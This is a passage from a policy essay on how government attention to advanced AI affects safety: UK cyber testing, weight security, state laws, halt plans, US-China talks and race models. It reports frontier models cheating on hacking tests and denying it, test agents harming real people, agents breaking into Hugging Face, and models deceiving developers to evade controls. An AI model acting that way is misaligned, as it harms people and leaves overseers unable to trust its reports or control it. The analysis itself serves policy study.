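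Events have since reversed the mood. Von der Leyen wants to slow the most advanced AI, Burnham warns of a tipping point, and on 4 December King Charles and representatives of four AI companies presented principles that mention "potential existential risks", according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Most of this is also talk, and it could fade as the talk of 2023 did. Britain still has no frontier AI law more than two years after Labour promised one.

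Kraus's warning about time has held up better than his account of a general retreat. He feared that governments which let cooperation lapse would later be "scrambling to act under intense time pressure". Burnham hopes G20 leaders will sign his compact in November 2027, but he has already conceded that the world can't wait that long.

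## How attention can make advanced AI safer

A government that worries about AGI can test models, help developers protect their models from theft, pass binding rules, preserve its ability to stop development later, and make agreements with rival states. Each of these needs something that companies lack, such as the power to fine or the authority to negotiate with China. Governments have made the most progress on testing.

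### Independent tests

A government that doesn't run its own tests has to take a developer's word for what a model can do. To run them, it must hire people the developers also want to hire, give them secure computers, and get models before the public does. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually manages all of this. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded state AI body in the world.

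On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI deliberately left a way into the networks in its earlier tests, but not in this one. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had helped review the design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI told it only to recover the scrambled password of the research systems' administrator. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own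 tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in earlier tests of this type.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, but took nearly three times as long and cost two and a half times as much. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least 78%.

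The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network had automatic protection but no staff watching for intruders, and it lacked one of Windows' standard defences for stored passwords. A mistake in the router's settings also let a model pretend to be inside the network already. The test is good evidence that these models can find a way in that nobody planted, but much weaker evidence of how they would do against a bank with a competent security team.

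The results changed British officials' advice. The NCSC told organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to take old systems offline. AISI had also shown the prime minister its findings before he called on 30 November for a clear line on human control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published its results. The company says the public version has stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested. OpenAI could have released the model whatever AISI found, so the test's clearest effect was on people who defend networks.

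Those people can get a rough deadline from another AISI study. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and AISI found that two recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven, an open model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between about March and June 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from two models, but a company that has put off replacing its old servers might reasonably plan around it.

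Test results can also be unreliable. In July AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). An evaluator who looks only at the score may therefore credit a model with a skill it doesn't have.

Testing can do harm too. In August AISI reported that agents it had connected to the internet for a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and changed how it designs tests. It resumed most of the work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

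Access is still the biggest weakness. In September, the White House requested that new models be kept from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request applied to Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* explains that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies. That is a sensible precaution for the United States, but it meant that closer attention from the American government left the British government knowing less about the new models.

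### Protection against theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte. Over a steady one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy that much data in a little over two hours. The thief could then remove the safeguards, so AISI's tests of models without safeguards are a fair guide to what a stolen model could do.

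Good security can also give developers more time for safety work. In September Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more. A developer with a lead that long could delay a release for three months to check the model's behaviour and still be ahead. If Chinese intelligence can quickly copy the weights, the lead is worth much less, and even a cautious developer may see little reason to delay.

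Companies can encrypt their files and restrict access to them, but they can't match a foreign intelligence service on their own. A government can tell them who is attacking and how, vet their staff, and test their defences by having its own hackers try to break in. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US government, set out five levels of security. The highest is meant to hold off the most capable states. They thought it was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

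Even with that help, security could fail. The NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy, and two models still got in. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and that a developer could extract its own weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. Security measures also don't apply to weights a company chooses to publish. A government that treats a model as a state secret will also want fewer outsiders to examine it, including foreign evaluators and academics who might notice a flaw.

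### Binding rules

A voluntary promise covers only the companies that make it, and the company most likely to cause a disaster may not be among them. A law can also cover companies that promised nothing. To pass and enforce one, legislators have to agree on which developers it applies to and fund officials who can tell when a developer has broken it.

Congress has not passed such a law for frontier developers, so states have written their own. The main ones are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Both put their heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order.

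| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish safety protocols; report incidents |
| Time allowed to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

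SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement because it includes models that developers never release, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report losing control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round its controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that California's law didn't require a report. OpenAI traced the attack to the agents on 20 July, so any report would have been due by 4 August under California's deadline, or by 23 July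 under New York's.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to 3% of that, or $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. Both states also let developers write their own safety frameworks, so a company that promises little can comply easily. But the laws make it risky to publish a strong framework and then ignore it, because an employee who notices can report the company without losing their job.

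The federal government could also eliminate the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace them with a weaker federal law.

### Keeping the option to stop

Most governments don't want to halt AI development today. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett argues that they are losing the ability to halt it later if they change their minds, and that some of the losses will be permanent. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

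Barnett starts from a plan for a halt. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and inspect each other. They would also restrict research into cheaper training. People could keep using existing models, so the plan would require giving up less than it first appears. He then lists 15 developments that would make the plan difficult or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

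| What changes | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips spread too widely to track; too many factories make new ones | Developers learn to fool the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Better algorithms make training cheaper; new methods need less training | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | |
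| Dangerous models | Somebody develops one; somebody releases one; an AI that can survive without people gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states | Companies lobby; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

Barnett argues that merely developing a dangerous model is nearly irreversible because no developer can prove that it has deleted every copy. Even an honest government could not convince its rivals that the model was gone, so they would have to monitor every computer able to run it, which is much harder than monitoring the few sites able to train it. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or do much of the work of building one that could. By that definition, developing a model that automates AI research may be nearly irreversible even before the model has hurt anybody.

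Better algorithms are a slower threat to a treaty that limits only computing power. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today, and that a cluster small enough to hide could manage 10²⁴, a thousandth as many. Hidden clusters would close that gap in about 6.3 years at the lower rate and 1.7 years at the higher one. The treaty might therefore work for less than one presidential term, which is why Barnett's plan also restricts research.

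He doesn't ask governments to stop anything yet. He recommends that they do five things now:

- find out where AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location
- keep the manufacture of chips in a few places
- develop ways to check what a chip is doing without revealing everything on it
- make developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips
- start talks between the United States and China

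Barnett thinks these measures would have relatively minor downsides. That seems right for monitoring research and talks, but less so for the chip measures. He suggests limiting how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and having them rent computing power from large providers instead. This would make chips easier to count, but it would also make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few large companies. Foreign governments may also not want to buy American chips that report their location.

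His argument for acting early doesn't show that 2026 is the right year. He writes that governments shouldn't wait for clearer signs because nobody can see a point of no return in advance, but the same reasoning would have supported action in 2016 and will support it in 2036 if AGI still hasn't arrived. The case for acting now has to rest on the measures being cheap and on the specific trends he cites, such as chip smuggling and published research on training across scattered sites.

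The United States already does some of what Barnett wants, for other reasons. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). American companies' chips would be easier to track if they stayed in the country.

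The chip restrictions could also work against Barnett. Trump observed that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". A large Chinese chip industry would give the world a second supply chain, which American officials could not monitor without Beijing's consent. Barnett emphasizes controlling the machines that make chips, which would slow that industry down. But in the long run, a halt that includes China will need China's agreement.

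### Agreements between Washington and Beijing

Many officials oppose strict rules, arguing that China would keep developing advanced AI anyway. Only an agreement between governments that lets each side check on the other can remove that objection. Smaller agreements can help before then. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A phone call could prevent a crisis if they believed the caller.

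At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, due to hold its next exchange by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident, although American negotiators had earlier proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

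Trump did not present the deal as a step towards slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, because it was leading, it had no reason to open up its work to China. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the US and China, and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would be more useful than a hotline because it could prevent incidents. It would also be easier to agree on than a limit on training,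 since neither side would have to give up a model. The main difficulty is that a good test for dangerous hacking skills is also a guide to building them.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The next day Trump told reporters that they would establish "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". This was a change of tone from his remarks in September, but he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

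The most specific result concerned the armed forces. Bessent said both leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The new understanding is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. Neither government has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A general who approves a target list that an AI drew up seconds earlier is arguably "involved". The understanding also would not restrain a private company's model.

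The incident channel didn't seem to be working yet either. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two governments had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of incidents, but what it would cover and how it would work remained unclear. The new American chip restrictions took effect on the day the leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). An analyst quoted there thinks Xi's aim in these summits is to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", which may well be true of trade. On AI, both governments have reasons to keep talking, because an escaped agent could harm either of them.

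### Do governments only do the minimum?

Attention may produce only weak measures. In an online discussion soon after ChatGPT came out, one writer on AI governance argued that officials can be ambitious on issues that hardly anyone follows, but that when many people care about an issue, officials do the minimum that satisfies voters and powerful interests. The writer expected AI to become such an issue, and thought weak rules would achieve little before 2030 because greatly reducing the danger would take strong ones, such as making developers cut their best models off from the internet during training. The writer had more hope of persuading companies directly, and was somewhat less pessimistic about the EU because its officials are further removed from voters' daily worries.

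Another participant replied, citing the history of hacking, that states will end up directing advanced AI even if private companies invent it. Governments came to fund, regulate and direct much of the work on cyber weapons and defence, though people in the late 1990s and 2000s had expected private firms to dominate it. Contractors and criminals still build many of the tools, but governments were behind some of the largest attacks, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

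American state laws fit the pessimistic account well. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year and to be able to shut down their models. The bill drew worldwide attention, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires neither. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal. Nobody has yet said what Trump's guardrails with Xi are, and until someone does, they also look like the least that a worried public would accept. The EU's binding rules for frontier models fit the exception.

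The reply is more convincing on testing and chips. No statute gave the White House power over what OpenAI and Anthropic showed AISI, yet a request from one office was enough to hold back new models. In October 2022 the Commerce Department cut China off from the best AI chips with a rule that few American voters noticed. Officials could protect model weights in the same way, since both parties dislike Chinese theft and the issue draws almost no protests. However, the pessimist would also expect officials to act boldly on technical subjects the public ignores, so these cases don't clearly favor either account.

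The hacking precedent is also only partly reassuring. States took charge of a technology they didn't invent, but they often used it to attack each other. A government that directs AI development in the same way might protect the weights well and still refuse to let anyone slow down. The participant who raised the precedent claimed only that states would matter, and the pessimist had already conceded that their influence might be large and harmful.

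The minimum a government must do to satisfy voters depends on what they know, though the pessimist treats it as fixed. Before AI agents had broken into anything, a speech might have been enough, but after the summer of 2026 the White House wanted auditors and dates. Most voters still can't tell a strong audit from a weak one, so a government can satisfy them with a weak one. Published test results make that harder, because anyone can understand that a model broke into a network twelve times out of twelve and can ask a minister what has changed since.

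The pessimist also asked for an example of a useful rule softer than locking up models during training. California's summaries of internal risk might be one. Barnett's chip register is another, because it doesn't stop anyone from training anything. If a government later decides it must halt development, its ability to do so could depend on a register it began in 2026.

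## How attention can start or speed up a race

A government that believes AGI is near may decide that its country has to build it first. In November 2024, a congressional commission urged American lawmakers to pursue that goal. Economists and political scientists have used game theory to work out when this kind of competition makes a disaster more likely, and their models describe fairly precisely how government attention could do harm.

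### The race model

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

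Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Going just below it gives the rival an expected payoff of about s − d. If the rival lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the rival. The rival therefore holds back as long as s − d is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

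With a lead of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe and still win when enmity is 0.3. At an enmity of 0.6 its safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, and at an enmity of 1 the chance is 70%. No team in the model wants a disaster or misjudges how likely one is, but the leader takes the risk because more caution would let a more reckless team win. For example, if the leader raised its safety level from 0.5 to 0.51 at an enmity of 0.6, the rival would do better to win with a safety level of just under 0.21 than to let the leader win.

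Enmity is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference in value between winning and a disaster. A briefing on AGI can change either difference. In the table below, officials on both sides start with the same view, the units are arbitrary, and the lead is always 0.3.

| What officials believe | Winning | Rival wins | Disaster | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
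| Starting view | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.6 | 50% |
| A rival with AGI would dominate them | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| An AI disaster would be far worse than they thought | 100 | 40 | −100 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Both | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0.5 | 40% |

The race becomes more dangerous when officials are convinced that AGI is powerful, and safer when they are convinced that it could be catastrophic. Vice President Vance's interview about *AI 2027* had elements of both, as he worried about AI and about Americans living under Chinese AI. The calculation also shows that the rival's enmity matters most, because it limits how careful the leader can be. While American companies are ahead, how careful they can be depends heavily on how much Beijing fears losing.

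Some theorists doubt that fear of a disaster deters anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a disaster that reduces every player's payoff equally. The harm cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the decision to deploy or wait. It doesn't cancel out in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team that takes more precautions makes a disaster less likely. Which model fits depends on what officials think their own restraint would achieve. A minister who expects China to build the same system just as recklessly has no reason to hold back, however terrible the disaster.

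The race model optimistically assumes that a team can always achieve complete safety by going more slowly. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superhuman AI will do what its developers intend. If alignment turns out to be very hard, even a team with a huge lead and no enemies might cause a disaster.

### Enmity, teams and subsidies

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes enmity to existing rivalry and to how much the technology would change the balance of power. The second factor is why even bitter enemies don't take large risks to build a slightly better fighter jet. Forecasts of AGI increase enmity through this second factor. An official who learns that AI may soon do the work of every scientist and general has a new reason to fear losing, even if relations with China haven't changed.

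In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Someone who means the slogan literally has an enmity above 1, a value that Armstrong and colleagues excluded from their model.

Attention can also add teams, for example if a government that had left AGI to private companies starts its own project. When every team knows the others' capabilities, enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because extra teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. A new national project would have little effect on this calculated risk if it were years behind, but much more if the government bought the chips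 and hired the researchers needed to catch up.

Governments can widen a lead by subsidising one side or by restricting the other's access to chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competitors that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In their model, if one competitor can buy computing power cheaply enough, its rivals can't realistically compete, and it can spend most of its resources on safety. As the price it pays falls to zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%.

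When better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a smaller subsidy for one competitor can instead make a disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples, where a subsidised competitor pays half price, the safest policy under these conditions is to subsidise nobody. Even subsidising the more safety-conscious side can raise the risk, because the other side may cut corners to keep up.

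Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer at many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them in general. They also assume that the prize for winning is fixed. But a company that earns more from a better model, or a government that wants a stronger army, might use a huge subsidy to go faster. This seriously weakens the case for using their first result to justify a national AI programme. Most real subsidies are also moderate, and the model's results are least reassuring in that range.

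### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing less can make a race safer. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster with two teams. The capability range measures how much a team's ability matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

| Capability range and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
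|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less to gain from gambling. But developers know a lot about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble, and a very reckless team wins only if all its rivals are weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader gambles if a rival is close behind. Publicity is therefore more dangerous in the third row, where capability matters a lot, and less dangerous in the first, where enmity is lower.

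Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins, so that a lead only improves a team's chances, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 86% at 6 and 95% at 10. In the example they simulated, with an enmity of 0.9, publishing capabilities made a disaster less likely when decisiveness was below about 6 and more likely when it was above. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a team little, and a team that learns it is far behind may give up. In a very decisive race, two teams that discover they are level will both drop their precautions.

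Officials' expectations about AGI timelines can also affect a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that officials who expect fast and certain progress will probably think the race is decisive, and they warn that unjustified hype could lead governments to take needless risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which confidence about how to reach superintelligence encourages racing and moderate uncertainty makes a pause more attractive.

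The two forecasters who expect AGI by late 2034 would influence a minister differently. One thinks a breakthrough could come in any year, so extra spending would bring an uncertain advantage. The other extrapolates a steady trend, which suggests that the country with more chips will reliably reach AGI first. The second forecast gives a minister more reason to race, although it puts a much lower probability on AGI within three years. In discussing hype, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and that part of their argument is now outdated. Governments have better evidence of fast progress than they did then, but an accurate forecast gives them just as strong an incentive to cut corners as an exaggerated one.

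Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its arsenal. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly demonstrated what Soviet engineers could do, and the United States sped up its programme and launched a satellite in January 1958.

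These cases show that information can change how fast a country builds, but they are weaker evidence about safety, since a country can build a thousand missiles carefully. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose one example for each combination of public or secret capabilities and large or small gaps, rather than testing the model on every technology race they could find.

A later model supports openness more strongly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster. Suppose that racing at full speed would make both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers their annual profit growth by about five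 percentage points, so they do better by slowing down together only if the effective risk from racing is above about 5% a year.

Even when slowing down would benefit both companies, each may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain, because a company can break an informal agreement and build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single choice and has no agreement to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so they can use information to check that the other is keeping to the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

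Publishing capabilities is most likely to lower the risk when progress is uncertain, when rivals are not very hostile, when one is far enough behind to give up, or when they are trying to keep an agreement. It is most dangerous when two hostile rivals are nearly level, each is sure that a small lead is enough to win, and nothing restrains them. Governments can also choose who gets the information. California requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal models, which can inform officials without showing the Chinese government how close the race is.

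### Securitisation and the rhetoric of a race

Political scientists say a politician "securitises" an issue by presenting it as a threat to the state's survival, which justifies exceptional measures if the audience agrees. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security* (1998). Politicians can call for exceptional measures by warning that AI could kill everyone or that China could win the race, but the measures would differ. All countries share the risk of being killed by AI, so they have a reason to cooperate. The fear of losing to a rival gives each country a reason to hurry, and a national security ministry will find that threat more familiar.

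Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is risky even if nobody is racing. It makes careful discussion of how to use the technology harder, and it can start the race it describes. Officials who hear that a rival is racing may start racing too, which gives the rival reason to believe the same about them. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes the related point that a precaution which seems reasonable to one side can look like aggression to the other. For example, if America builds a data centre in case China races, Chinese officials could conclude that America is already racing.

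In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They note that technology companies do much of the lobbying and have an interest in policies that favour competition. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology in AI than in the nuclear arms race.

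A company can profit from warning about China and still be right, and China's aims are hard to read from public statements. But officials who are unsure of those aims should give some weight to the possibility that their own speeches will influence them. Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which comes close to telling Beijing that its enmity should be 1.

### Does a secure lead buy safety?

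Supporters of competition reply that somebody will build AGI and that a country with a comfortable lead can take more care. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver". In his view, the country could use part of its lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

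The race model partly supports him. At an enmity of 0.6, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. But the leader's safety depends on the ratio of its lead to its rival's enmity, so a longer lead helps only if it grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does. If the effort to extend the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 raised enmity from 0.6 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 60%.

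The laggard may also gamble on a risky technology. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use such a technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related earlier work by Eoghan Stafford and others found that a larger gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore weakest when rival countries see AGI as a matter of survival, as he wants Americans to.

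A lead also has to last, and theft of a model's weights could erase it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that even espionage that stops short of stealing the weights could deprive the leader of a substantial part of its advantage.

The leader must then be willing to slow down, which Trump ruled out in September. Politicians who win support for a lead by calling it essential may find it very hard to justify giving some of it up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader eventually pauses if the risk is high enough, but by then AI may already be beyond what safety research can handle.

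In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the power that makes superintelligence seem worth racing for also makes the race dangerous, and that the danger grows with that power. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over everyone else, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the owner gets it. Losing control of a system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous, and a government that did control it could use it against its own citizens.

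They conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Critics of a pause usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. The difference matters because reliable evidence that China isn't racing would give the United States a reason to hold back only in a trust dilemma.

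In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose whether to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think losing control of AI would be bad enough, and both race if they fear it much less than defeat. Between these extremes, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking it. In that last case, a leader that used its lead to work on safety would give the laggard a chance to overtake it.

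The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its model shows that a pause can be in a state's interest under some assumptions about what states believe, but it doesn't establish whether Washington and Beijing hold those beliefs.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also reject an American rush to build superintelligence, because they expect rivals to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They hope the threat will deter every state from attempting such a rush, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No lead is secure if sabotage is easy, but the harder sabotage is, the safer a lead becomes and the weaker their deterrent.

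Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would bomb the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons. They add that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to start a war over it, although they may also neglect the danger of losing control. Official attention could remove this protection, because a government convinced that its rival was months from decisive power might take risks that a sceptical one would not.

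A secure lead can make AGI safer, but only if the leading country protects its models, avoids terrifying its rivals and is willing to stop, all of which are hard. If it gains the lead by speeding up its own developers, they have less time to make dangerous systems safe. Slowing a rival through chip controls doesn't bring those systems closer, but it can increase the rival's fear of losing.

A country that is ahead could also give up some of its advantage to get a rival to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the prize is large, the deal works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the laggard has nearly caught up, it would rather compete.

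### The call for a Manhattan Project and the Genesis Mission

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest official case for a race. Its 2024 annual report urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give its highest procurement priority to the supplies those companies needed.

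This recommendation is hard to explain without belief in AGI, since a commission that only wanted better chatbots or more productive factories would have had no reason to mention AGI. It shows that people with access to Congress saw the prospect of AGI as a reason to speed up. But a recommendation is one of the weakest forms of attention. Thirteen months later, Congress created the Pentagon committee that is studying AGI, a much more modest step than building it.

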